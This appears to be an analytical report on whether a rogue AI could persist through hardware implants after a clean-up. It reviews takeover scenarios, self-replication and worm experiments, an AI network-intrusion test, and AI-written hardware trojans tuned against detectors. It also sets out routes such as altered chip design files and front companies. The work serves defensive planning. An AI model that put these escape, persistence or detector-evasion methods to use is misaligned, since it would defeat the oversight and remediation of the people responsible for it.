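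In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make the same distinction between an AI in a few known places and one that has spread. They consider it fairly straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI confined to data centres. In their pessimistic case, the AI has many copies on consumer hardware or on a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and they write that tracking these down could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

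### AI 2027 and other stories

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its increasingly capable AI systems. Early in the story, the company's safety team finds that a system called Agent-2 could probably hack into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The team has not found that Agent-2 would try to do this.

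In the ending where the race between companies and countries continues, the later systems do not need to escape. Agent-4 is misaligned but stays in OpenBrain's data centres, where the company trusts it with cybersecurity and with designing its successor, Agent-5. Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup, but it holds back because humans could probably still "pull the plug". (Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that there is no single plug, because a powerful AI runs across many computers.) Instead, Agent-5 keeps running with human permission, by making itself so useful that nobody in power wants to turn it off.

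Hardware comes in later, when the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor and its hardware. An AI that designs chips could presumably hide a trojan in them, but nothing in the story indicates that they do. The AIs do the design work with official approval, when humans have already lost control in practice. This is quite different from an implant that survives a determined clean-up.

*What if Agent 4 breaks out*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares four other stories about AIs that escape. In the first, an AI called U3 slips out undetected through an insecure cloud server and works with the copy still inside the company. In the second, Clippy uses a flaw in the core of Linux to take over a billion devices, and governments fail to lock down the internet because it has too many independent connections. In the third, weaker AIs infect computers as malware. In the fourth, ALICE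 makes threats and bargains with the US president, but the post's summary does not explain how it would survive a clean-up.

| Scenario or plan | What the AI's survival depends on |
|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher | Pieces of the model on many consumer devices |
| Vermeer | Copies around the world, and backups |
| Barnett and colleagues, pessimistic case | Copies on consumer hardware or a botnet |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Human permission; later, hardware that AIs design openly |
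| The U3 story | An undetected copy outside the company and another inside |
| The Clippy story | A billion hijacked devices |
| The story of weaker AIs | Malware on many computers |
| The ALICE story | Nothing specified |

The table includes neither hidden implants nor firmware. Because these scenarios do not use implants, they are not weakened by the fact that nobody has proved Bloomberg's chips existed. Adding an implant to defend a scenario introduces a new assumption that has to be argued for separately.

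### Keeping access and keeping the model

For a human intruder, persistence means keeping access to a machine. An AI also needs at least one complete copy of its weights to survive somewhere. An implant can help with access, but it is far too small to store a large model.

The BMC firmware that Markettos examined for the Supermicro board was 32 MiB in size. A flash chip of that capacity holds

32 × 1,024 × 1,024 = 33,554,432 bytes

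or about 34 million. Now take a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored compactly at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the model needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes

That is roughly 15,000 times the chip's capacity. The stolen model in *AI 2027* takes up about 3 terabytes, which would fill about 90,000 chips. Even a small model with 27 billion parameters would fill about 400.

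An AI could in theory spread its weights over the flash chips of thousands of servers, but each chip also has to hold its BMC's firmware. If a tenth of each chip were free, the trillion-parameter model would need about 150,000 servers. It also could not run there, because BMC processors are only about as fast as an old mobile phone's. Ordinary disks are a much better hiding place. At one gigabyte per device, Gruetzemacher's method would need 500 consumer devices to hold the same model, or 5,000 if the AI kept ten copies of each piece in case some owners wiped their devices.

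However, 34 million bytes is plenty for a program that opens a connection and downloads something larger. LoJax did something similar on a small scale when it put its files back on a freshly installed disk. An implant could let an AI back into a machine in the same way if a copy was still running or stored somewhere else.

If both the implant and a copy of the model survive, the AI can return to a cleaned server once the server is back online. If only the copy survives, the AI has to break in again, which may not be hard if the owner never fixed the original flaw. If only the implant survives, the AI is gone. The implant could still do damage, since iLOBleed wiped disks without any AI behind it. It might also download an openly published model, but this would bring back the rogue AI only if that AI was itself a published model.

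An implant would probably be most valuable to an AI that had lost the data centres and survived only in Gruetzemacher's slow, scattered form. Such an AI would have its weights but little computing power. Implants in AI servers could let it use those servers again without a new break-in, but only once they were reconnected.

### What AI systems have done in tests

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines "persistence" as an AI continuing to operate despite attempts to shut it down. In February 2026, it reported that researchers had demonstrated this only in certain laboratory settings. Models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In at least one experiment, researchers presented code and weights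 to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. The report judged that the gap between such results and robust persistence "remains large".

Part of that assessment soon became outdated. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that an openly available model, Qwen3.6-27B, had copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, using a different vulnerability at each step. An AI that breaks into other people's machines does not need to pass an identity check to rent one. In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) described a worm that spread through an isolated test network using an AI model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm was resilient because every copy could keep trying.

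These results make the scenarios with many copies considerably more credible, but they lend much less support to hardware persistence. In both experiments the copies were ordinary software, which a clean reinstall would presumably remove, and neither experiment showed an AI getting back into a machine after its owner had cleaned it. Other tests also concentrate on copying. In one from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an automated process repeatedly scales down an agent's services to test whether the agent will replicate itself under threat of termination.

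The experiments also don't show that an AI would do this on its own initiative. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

The warning about a large gap still holds for persistence in hardware, but it no longer accurately describes how well AI systems can copy themselves.

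### The case for assuming the worst

Some planners would assume that a rogue AI can do anything the best state agencies can do, and probably more. On this view, nobody should trust a machine the AI has controlled, however thoroughly its owner has cleaned it. None of the works above puts it quite this way, but Gruetzemacher's remark about replacing infrastructure comes closest.

There are good arguments for this position. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, so the defender may not think of the method the AI uses. A superhuman AI should also be able to do at least what state agencies have done, and the NSA's own catalogue lists BULLDOZER, a hardware implant for desktop PCs, as deployed. It would be odd to plan for an AI that surpasses human experts at nearly everything but not at hardware implants.

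Inspection offers little reassurance either, since it can miss both Hudson's device and the lookalike cells that Dorschel's team identified.

Reconnecting a compromised server would be a much worse mistake than scrapping clean ones. Scrapping them wastes money and time, but reconnecting a compromised server could return an AI to powerful hardware, and Gruetzemacher notes that the AI would have learned from its first failure.

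Hardware may matter even more if defenders build their off switches into it. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Gruetzemacher also recommends hardware-enforced controls. An AI that had compromised the hardware might be able to disable the switch as well as survive the clean-up.

An unlimited adversary defeats every remedy, including replacement, because new servers come from factories and design software that the AI might also have compromised. If planners assume that it did, they have no reason to prefer rewriting flash chips to replacing boards, or replacing boards to doing nothing, so the assumption doesn't help them plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own work, writing that much of the project's value "would be lost" if they simply claimed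 that a superior intelligence would find some way to win.

Gruetzemacher's better answer is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. He builds on a RAND framework meant to force a superintelligent attacker to use methods with a significant chance of failure or detection. Applied to hardware, this suggests that planners should assume extreme skill but not unlimited access, because even a brilliant attacker can't add a chip to a board that neither it nor anyone helping it has ever been able to touch.

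### The case for using only demonstrated steps

Other analysts would limit a scenario to steps that somebody has shown to work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give much of the reasoning behind this view. They treat a catastrophe as a sequence of events, each of which needs its own argument, and warn that "evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway".

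BULLDOZER, Hudson's device and the experiment with Qwen don't involve an AI placing an implant, though someone who considers them together may feel that an AI with hidden implants is nearly a demonstrated threat.

Implants are also suspiciously convenient for anyone writing a takeover scenario. They tend to appear just when the humans are about to win, and a failed search can't rule them out, as with the alleged board that Bloomberg never produced. Defenders can learn little from a scenario that adds an undetectable implant whenever the AI is in difficulty.

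Defenders have limited time and money, and attackers have already used firmware implants. Fixing how BMCs check their updates would stop attacks that are known to work, whereas replacing whole data centres would cost vastly more and might address a threat that does not exist.

However, the strict rule goes further than Sienicki and Sienicki, who ask for an "empirical or theoretical argument" at each step, not necessarily a demonstration. Insisting on a demonstration would have misled planners before. Attackers were using iLOBleed the year before Amnpardaz announced it, and the rule would have excluded it until then. A planner who relied on the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026 would have considered self-replication unreliable, three months before a fairly small model managed it across three continents.

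The rule is also less suited to takeover scenarios than to accounts of what attackers can do today, where it works well. Takeover scenarios are usually about a future AI with abilities that no current system has, so a ban on undemonstrated steps would exclude most of the subject. It is easier to defend the more moderate version, which allows a scenario to include an unproven step if the step is labeled as unproven and comes with a specific reason to think it would work.

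Analysts who go by the evidence and planners who assume the worst would treat many machines alike. Neither group should trust a server just because its operating system has been reinstalled. They would disagree about a server whose owner has rewritten every flash chip with an external programmer. The analysts would put it back into service, while the planners would scrap it. Which group is right depends largely on whether the AI could ever have had access to the server's hardware or to the factory that made it.

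## Whether an AI attacker could get an implant into hardware

The disagreement over a thoroughly cleaned server is mostly about physical access. An AI acts through networks, where it can copy itself, alter files and send messages. An implant has to be physically made and installed by a person or machine. A spy agency can send its own staff, but an AI would have to hire or deceive people, or alter the files that factory equipment follows.

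### Design files, assembly lines and parcels

Altering a chip's design files takes the least physical work, because the factory builds whatever the files describe. An AI could do its whole part remotely. It could break into the company that designs the chip or a supplier that contributes part of the design, or tamper with the finished files on their way to the factory. Dorschel and colleagues list the submission portal and file storage among the possible targets at that last stage.

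Once the factory has made the chip's masks, changing the design files does nothing unless the designers order a revision. An altered design must also pass simulations, automatic comparisons between its successive versions, and electrical tests of the finished chips. A change to the early source code goes through more of these checks than a change to the final layout, but the comparisons would treat the altered code as correct, as with King's hidden processor mode.

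To substitute a component at assembly, an AI could design a false part and alter the program that controls where the factory's machines place each part. But the machines can fit only parts that someone has loaded into them, so somebody would have to make the false part, deliver it and load it. Altering the firmware at the factory would be easier, as it would also have been in the attack Bloomberg alleged.

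Interdiction is mostly manual work. An AI could find an order, track the parcel and perhaps change the delivery address, but a person has to open the server, fit the implant and reseal the box, as the NSA's staff did. If that took two hours per server, 10,000 servers would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year.

The times in this table are estimates, and they would vary a good deal between products.

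| Route | Steps an AI could do remotely | Steps that need people or machines on site | Time before the altered hardware is in service | Checks it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering design files | Break in, design the change and insert it | None by the attacker; the factory makes the altered chip | One to three years from source code; six months or more from the finished layout | Simulation, comparison of design versions, electrical tests, dismantling of sample chips |
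| Substituting a component at assembly | Design the part, place orders, alter the parts list and placement program | Make the part, deliver it and load it; possibly alter test equipment | Three months to a year | Checks on suppliers, cameras, electrical tests, the customer's inspection |
| Interdiction | Find, track and perhaps redirect a shipment | Open the server, fit the implant and reseal the box | Days or weeks, once the implant exists | Seals, delivery records, the customer's inspection |

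### Why an AI would have to prepare early

None of these routes reaches a server already running in a data centre, because adding a part means opening the machine. An AI could reconfigure an FPGA over the network if the server has one, but the owner can undo that, as with a firmware change, by rewriting the memory that holds the configuration. An AI that decided to seize a data centre today could use only implants that it or somebody else had arranged earlier.

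Altered parts also spread slowly once they start shipping. Suppose that owners replace their servers at a steady rate over *L* years, and that a share *s* of new servers contains the altered part. After *t* years, up to a maximum of *L*, the share of all servers that contain it is

s × t / L

If the part is in 30% of new servers and a server lasts five years, 6% of servers have it after one year. Including another year to manufacture the chip, reaching that share takes two years. The share would rise faster in AI data centres because they are growing. If the number of servers in them doubled in a year, at least half would be new, and at least 15% would have the part.

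Developers now replace their leading models within months. If the altered chips took two years to arrive, the model that started the operation would probably be out of service by then. It would have to keep a copy of itself running somewhere, or rely on a successor that shared its goals and knew how to trigger the implant. This is possible, but it is one more step that would have to succeed.

Defenders can rule out an implant arranged by the AI in any server that was built before the AI existed and that nobody has opened since. Boards from old stock may therefore be safer replacements than new ones. An old board could still contain a government's implant, and an AI might discover or steal the means of activating it.

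### The Zero Energy test

AI systems are already good at breaking into networks. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models beat a much harder simulation.

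Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a way to break in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. They had to obtain the password hash of the research division's administrator, which would give them control of the division's Windows systems.

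*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With 12 successes in 12 runs, its true success rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

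Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states, though a misaligned AI might well ignore or evade such safeguards anyway. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the others:

- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI team responded to incidents.
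- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because it worked badly with the simulation.
- The software patches dated from before September 2026.
- A misconfigured router let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines.

The network was also small and had no real users. But AISI thought that bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

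An AI looking for chip designs would have to break into a research network roughly like this one, so the result makes that step credible. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the operation, because the models only had to obtain one password hash, not change a design file unnoticed and keep the change in place through months of reviews. Nobody was responding to incidents, so the test could hardly measure how well the models would hide from a security team.

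### Hardware trojans written by AI

Once inside, the AI would need a trojan to insert. Chip designers describe a circuit in source code, which software converts into logic gates. Language models can edit this code much as they edit ordinary programs. *Unleashing GHOST* (2024) reported that trojans written by GPT-4 and two other models consistently evaded a detector. The test was weak because nobody had retrained the detector on trojans of this kind.

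Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanGYM*, made that objection and ran a harder test. They asked four models to insert each of four types of trojan into each of four designs (a memory, an encryption circuit, a communications port and a processor), which made 64 tasks. Software checked that the altered design compiled and still did its normal job. A detector trained on 884 clean designs and 3,536 with AI-written trojans then examined it. If the detector flagged the design, the model received the detector's scores and tried again, with up to four attempts in all.

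The table counts the outcomes that Sreekumar and colleagues list for each task.

| Model | Evaded the detector | Detected, and never evaded it | Never produced a usable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 23 | 18 | 23 |

The overall evasion rate was 36%, and Sreekumar and colleagues describe the other 64% as the detection rate. This flatters the detector, because in 23 of those 41 tasks the model never produced a usable design to detect. Among the tasks that did produce one, the models evaded the detector 56% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 11 cases out of 12. (A review by three members of the same team, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026), in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, gives an evasion rate of 83%, presumably from an earlier version of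 the work.)

Claude's first attempts evaded the detector only 12.5% of the time, so most of its success came from the feedback. A real attacker might not have the defender's detector to practise on, although an AI that had broken into the design company might find it there. The checks the paper describes tested whether each circuit still did its normal job, but didn't test whether the trojan worked when triggered.

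*CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) did test the triggers. The researchers used GPT-5, which Sreekumar's team had avoided because they expected its safeguards to make it refuse. A person chose a type of weakness from a public catalogue and a signal in the circuit to attack, and GPT-5 wrote the change. The 15 resulting trojans, spread across five designs, all compiled, worked when the researchers deliberately triggered them, and passed tests with up to 100,000 random inputs.

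100,000 inputs is a small test, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The one trojan whose code the paper prints sits in an encryption circuit and makes it encrypt the wrong data. Its trigger checks 16 bits of the input and key, so a random block of data has a 1 in 65,536 chance of activating it if the circuit is idle when the block arrives. Each block is 16 bytes long, so the trojan would corrupt about one block in every megabyte of random data. A manufacturer would probably notice this before selling the chip. An attacker could use a longer trigger, like the 64-bit number in the earlier example, but GPT-5 did not.

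Thangellamudi and colleagues also write that their trojans consistently evade existing detectors, but they report no test against one. Neither they nor Sreekumar's team reports manufacturing a chip. AI-written trojans have therefore been demonstrated only in source code and simulation, on designs far smaller than a server processor. In the GPT-5 experiment, a person made the main choices.

AI also helps the defenders. *TrojanLoC* (2025) describes a collection of more than 17,000 designs and a detector based on a language model. Knechtel and colleagues report that the detector scored 99% at identifying infected modules, on a measure that counts both missed trojans and false alarms. But detectors often do well on the kinds of trojan they were trained on, and the results with Claude suggest that an attacker who can adapt to the detector would lower that score.

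### AI in chip design, and people who might help

A misaligned AI might not have to break in, because chip designers increasingly use AI. Knechtel and colleagues describe language models developing from coding assistants into autonomous agents. If an AI were assigned to write part of a server chip's design, it could include a trojan from the start, and the logs would show no intrusion.

An attacker could also corrupt the tools used to design chips. Knechtel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted examples in a model's training data so that the model wrote trojans whenever a request contained a chosen word, such as "secure". *RTLGuard* (2026) warns that design companies may rely on models adapted by outsiders, whose full training history nobody can verify. An AI that corrupted such a model could affect chips at companies whose networks it had never entered.

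An AI attacker could get people to do the physical steps. With money and a convincing company name, it could order parts, hire a courier or send a factory a forged change to its parts list, and the workers might never learn whom they were working for. Mossad's front companies fooled Hezbollah in a comparable way, although Mossad had experienced officers and years to prepare. Helpers might not need much skill. Knechtel and colleagues report that contestants with little hardware expertise used AI to insert serious trojans into chip designs.

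These are good reasons not to treat the physical steps as an absolute barrier. They make the design-file route the most plausible of the three for an AI, especially one that already works for a chip company. They apply less to the other two routes, where every helper could talk, make a mistake or become suspicious.

### How many checks would have to fail

Any of several organisations with different interests could expose a hardware implant operation. Designers review the code, the factory tests the chips, the server maker tests the boards, and customers watch how the machines behave. If five independent checks each had a 30% chance of catching an altered part, the part would get past all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The operation also has to succeed at the first serious attempt, because a discovery would alert everyone else who had bought the same part.

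The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. If all five use the same altered design file as their reference, they may all miss the trojan. One forged but properly formatted change order could satisfy a buyer, an engineer and an inspector who each assume that somebody else has checked it. And if the same AI designs the chip, writes the tests and reviews the results, the tests and the review effectively amount to a single check.

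Having many people involved protects a server's owner less than it seems to, unless some of them work from separate information. A chip company could keep an early copy of its design on machines that no AI can reach, and have engineers write some tests from the original specification instead of the finished code. An AI would then have to deceive those engineers as well as alter the files.

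## How much weight an unproven capability should get

Nobody has measured how often spies add chips to server boards, or how often an AI would survive a clean-up. Rough probabilities are still useful for reasoning about both, as long as nobody mistakes them for measurements. The probabilities, factors and costs in the worked examples here are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can substitute another and see how much the answer changes.

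### Updating on the 2018 claim

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, to assess the claim that people working for China added chips to Supermicro boards, roughly as Bloomberg described in 2018. The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

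| Evidence | Illustrative factor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's sources, taken together | 5 | Five times as likely if the chips existed |
| No board, photograph or technical analysis in public | 1/10 | Ten times as likely if they did not |
| Detailed denials by Apple and Amazon | 1/2 | Twice as likely if they did not |

With an illustrative starting probability of 10%, the calculation is

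1/9 × 5 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/36

Odds of 1 to 36 are a probability of about 3%. The result depends a good deal on the starting probability. Someone who began at 50% would finish at 20%.

Believers would object most to the factor for the missing board, because they think secrecy explains its absence. Changing that factor from 1/10 to 1/3 raises the result to about 8%. The same secrecy might also have kept Apple's and Amazon's security chiefs from knowing, and giving their denials no weight raises the result to about 16%. But secrecy also kept many of Bloomberg's sources from checking what officials had told them. Lowering the sources' factor from 5 to 3, with the missing board at 1/3 and the denials at 1/2, gives about 5%.

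All of these results leave the story unlikely but possible, and they apply only to the 2018 version. A version with only a few altered boards would fit the silence better, but the testimony about almost 30 companies couldn't count as evidence for it.

### Why the sources get one factor between them

Giving each of Bloomberg's 17 sources a separate factor is valid only if each would have been right or wrong independently of the others. Even a factor of 2 for each would multiply to 131,072 and make the story more than 99% likely, despite the denials and the missing board.

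Suppose instead that there was a 20% chance that a garbled briefing, or something like it, would produce the same confident sources without any chips. The testimony can't be more than 100% likely if the chips were real, so its combined factor can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. This limit is the same for 17 sources or 170 if one mistake could have misled them all. Only a source with separate access to the facts, such as an engineer who had examined a board, would make a shared mistake less likely.

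Variety among the sources does not settle the matter. The China Project's *Experts doubt Chinese chip-hacking story* mentions that the US officials came from both the Obama and Trump administrations, but officials in a new administration can read their predecessors' files. Close agreement can even be a warning sign. In the interview that Gruber transcribed, FitzPatrick said he was surprised that his details were confirmed perfectly, partly because he doesn't expect even software people to describe hardware accurately every time.

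People are bad at allowing for this. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid volunteers to estimate a hidden number from computer-generated clues. In one round the number was 10,000, and four computers produced independent estimates of 2,543, 10,780, 6,898 and 8,708. One group saw all four, which average 7,232. The other group saw the first estimate and three messages that each averaged it with one of the others. They could have worked backwards to the same four estimates, but anyone who just averaged the four numbers they saw would have got 4,888, because the low first estimate was included in every one.

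Most volunteers corrected for the overlap either fully or hardly at all. The mistake nearly disappeared when there were only two messages, and most volunteers also avoided it after seeing both arrangements side by side. So they mainly had trouble noticing the overlap, not doing the arithmetic. For a news story, the remedy is to ask where each source got the information before counting sources.

Intelligence agencies have made the same mistake with far more at stake. In 2005, the WMD Commission reported on why US intelligence had wrongly concluded that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. According to a passage reproduced by the American Presidency Project, the daily briefings repeated claims from a handful of sources so often that the claims seemed to have far more independent support than they did. The commission also found that reasonable working assumptions had gradually become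 conclusions that almost nothing could overturn. It thought the agencies' estimate would have been far more defensible, though still wrong, if they had openly based it on Iraq's past behaviour. The equivalent for Supermicro would be to say only that China had the motive and the access.

Missing evidence is also a problem. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected fully for missing information, while many formed their beliefs as though it did not exist. Bloomberg's readers learned how many people had confirmed parts of the story, but not how many the reporters had asked. Owners who opened a server and found nothing odd also had little reason to announce it.

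### Why the verdict hardly affects takeover scenarios

Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, conceded in remarks published by the South China Morning Post that a supply-chain hack "is possible in theory" but added, "That is not the point." He was objecting that nobody had produced evidence of this particular operation. A planner considering AI takeover scenarios, however, needs to know whether hardware implants can work and whether an AI could get one into place. Whether China planted some in 2015 matters only as evidence on those two questions.

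Bloomberg's story is weak evidence that hardware implants are feasible, because there is better evidence that doesn't depend on it. Hudson showed that a device on the line from the flash chip can alter firmware, Elkins took over a firewall with a $2 chip, and NSA records describe interdiction and list a hardware implant as deployed.

Suppose a planner thinks an AI would have a 12% chance of returning to a cleaned server through its hardware if the Supermicro story is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. These numbers are illustrative, like the rest. Raising the probability of the story from 3% to 8% would then raise the planner's overall estimate by 0.1 percentage points. Certainty that the story was true would raise it by less than two points.

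Even if the story were true, it would be mixed news for a planner. It would show that someone could get malicious chips through a factory and into many companies, which no confirmed case has shown, but also that two of the customers found them. It would not answer the hardest question for a takeover scenario, which is whether an AI could do the same, since China had people near the factories and an AI might not.

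### Putting hardware into a scenario

Let *h* be the chance that an AI gets back into a cleaned system through hardware. Let *r* be the chance that it persists by other means if hardware fails, for example through a copy the defenders missed, a stolen password or infected firmware. The chance that it survives remediation is

S = h + (1 − h)r

The first term covers cases where hardware is enough, and the second covers cases where it isn't but something else works. The values in the table are illustrative.

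| Other means (*r*) | Survival if *h* is 2% | Survival if *h* is 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 68% | 7 points |
| 5% | 7% | 24% | 17 points |

Hardware matters most once the defenders have closed the other routes, because each percentage point added to *h* adds 1 − *r* points to the total. When *r* is 60%, most of the AIs that could return through hardware would have returned anyway, so a tenfold disagreement about *h* changes the total little. When *r* is 5%, going from the lowest estimate of *h* to the highest more than triples the total.

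This suggests reducing *r* before working on the hardware route. Removing the hardware route altogether would lower survival from 68% to 60%. Cutting *r* from 60% to 5% would lower it from 68% to 24%, even with the hardware route open. For most owners, *r* is probably closer to 60% than to 5%, given the BMC flaws that TechRadar reported in servers from many large makers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on checking whether states obey AI rules, applies similar reasoning to cheating. A state that wants to break the rules will try to get past the check least likely to catch it, so a set of checks is only about as good as its weakest one. An AI that can plan will presumably choose its way back on the same principle.

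The value of *h* is hard to choose. An implant can't store a large model, so an AI can return through hardware only if the implant is in the machine, still works after the cleaning, and reaches a complete copy of the AI's weights somewhere else. If, for illustration, the chances of these are 50%, 80% and 50%, *h* is 20%. Those chances are generous for something no AI is known to have done. With 25%, 40% and 20%, *h* is 2%.

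The two routes are also linked. If defenders have found and destroyed every copy of the weights, the implant has nothing to fetch, and *h* falls to zero along with much of *r*. High *h* with low *r* is most plausible when copies survive but can't do much, as with the pieces scattered across consumer devices in Gruetzemacher's example. A scenario writer who wants hardware to decide the outcome should therefore explain where the surviving copy is and why it couldn't return by an easier route.

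### Replacing servers or rewriting their firmware

Consider an owner with 10,000 servers that a rogue AI has controlled. Rewriting all the firmware directly costs $200 per server, and replacing the server costs $10,000. If the AI returns, the loss is $5 billion. All of these figures are illustrative. Replacement costs an extra

10,000 × ($10,000 − $200) = $98 million

It pays, on average, if it lowers the probability of the loss by more than

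$98 million ÷ $5 billion ≈ 2%

The 2% is the reduction in risk, which is smaller than the chance that an implant exists because replacement doesn't help if the AI would have come back some other way or if the new servers contain the same altered chip. If replacement closes the hardware route completely and the AI's survival always causes the loss, the reduction is *h*(1 − *r*).

| Hardware (*h*) | Other means (*r*) | Reduction in risk | Average loss averted | Worth $98 million? |
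|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 0.8 points | $40 million | No |
| 2% | 5% | 1.9 points | $95 million | Just short |
| 20% | 60% | 8 points | $400 million | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | 19 points | $950 million | Yes |

Planners who assume the worst and analysts who require demonstrated steps disagree here because they would choose different rows of the table. Price also matters, because servers full of AI processors cost far more than $10,000. At an illustrative $300,000 each, replacement would have to lower the risk by about 60 percentage points to be worthwhile, far more than in any row of the table.

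The owner has cheaper options than replacing everything. Gruetzemacher suggests that AI data centres might restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, and that leaving some containment measures in place indefinitely would keep a surviving AI from acting freely. An owner could do this on a small scale by returning cleaned servers to use on an isolated network. A dormant implant there might do no harm, but the servers would be much less useful.

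An organisation can get the probability of a threat badly wrong. In December 2011 the US Commerce Department warned one of its agencies, the Economic Development Administration, about a possible malware infection. A follow-up message said that only two computers were affected, but the agency misunderstood it and believed the infection was widespread (CNN, 2013). Although its outside contractor found no significant threat, the chief information officer decided that the only way to be completely safe was to destroy all the equipment, including televisions, mice and keyboards. The agency stopped after destroying $170,000 worth because it had run out of money to destroy more.

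The Economic Development Administration (EDA) spent 15 months and more than $2.7 million on its clean-up. A second agency that had received the same kind of warning removed its malware within weeks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Malware Infections on EDA's Systems Were Overstated* (2013) found that EDA wanted to make sure an infection could not persist, but that it did not need to replace its infrastructure. The department later used its existing IT services to restore nearly all of EDA's former capabilities in just over five weeks.

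An agency facing a capable AI would have better reasons to worry. Some caution was defensible here too, but the agency had already paid $823,000 for a contractor's investigation whose evidence should have lowered its estimate, and it mistakenly acted as if the estimate had not changed.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If the loss is $5 trillion instead of $5 billion, the same calculation justifies replacing the servers when doing so lowers the probability of that loss by about 1 in 51,000. If the loss is human extinction, and the planner assigns it a high enough value, almost any reduction in risk justifies replacement. The argument would then also support scrapping the replacement servers and every phone and router the AI might have accessed.

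Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe it, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile despite your tiny credence. Yudkowsky posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) and admitted he had no satisfactory answer. Claims about undetectable implants are open to the same abuse, because anyone writing a takeover scenario can set the stakes as high as they like.

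*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that some chances are too small to act on, however large the stakes, because anyone arguing for action can always inflate the stakes, so the probability has to be judged separately. The threshold is hard to set. A one-in-a-million risk per server looks negligible, but across 10,000 servers with independent risks, the chance that at least one is affected is about 1%. An owner who applied the rule server by server would ignore a risk large enough to matter for the whole data centre.

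In Russell's (2022) dialogue *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal's friend advises him to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of value. The advice fits the hardware case well, because nobody can tell a 1-in-50,000 chance of a working implant from a 1-in-5-million chance, and a decision that depends on the difference is based on noise. Replacing servers also carries small risks. If the AI had gained access to a chip designer's files, new servers might be more dangerous than old ones, and a planner who counts the remote chance of an implant in the old servers has to count this possibility too.

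A practical planner does best to compare ways of spending the money. Multiplying the loss by a thousand multiplies the value of every useful precaution by a thousand, so their ranking stays the same. Suppose *h* is 20%, *r* is 60%, and $98 million could either replace the servers or cut *r* in half. Replacing the servers lowers the chance of survival by 8 percentage points, and halving *r* lowers it by 24. Halving *r* is therefore the better purchase whether the loss is $5 billion or $5 trillion. With enough money it may be right to do both, but the size of the loss is not a reason to start with hardware.

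But EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that the label requires a very small probability as well as high stakes, and that people sometimes apply it to high stakes alone. A 2% chance of a $5 billion loss is an ordinary risk, the kind people insure against. A planner who has a specific reason to think the AI had access to the hardware can't dismiss the risk as a mugging.

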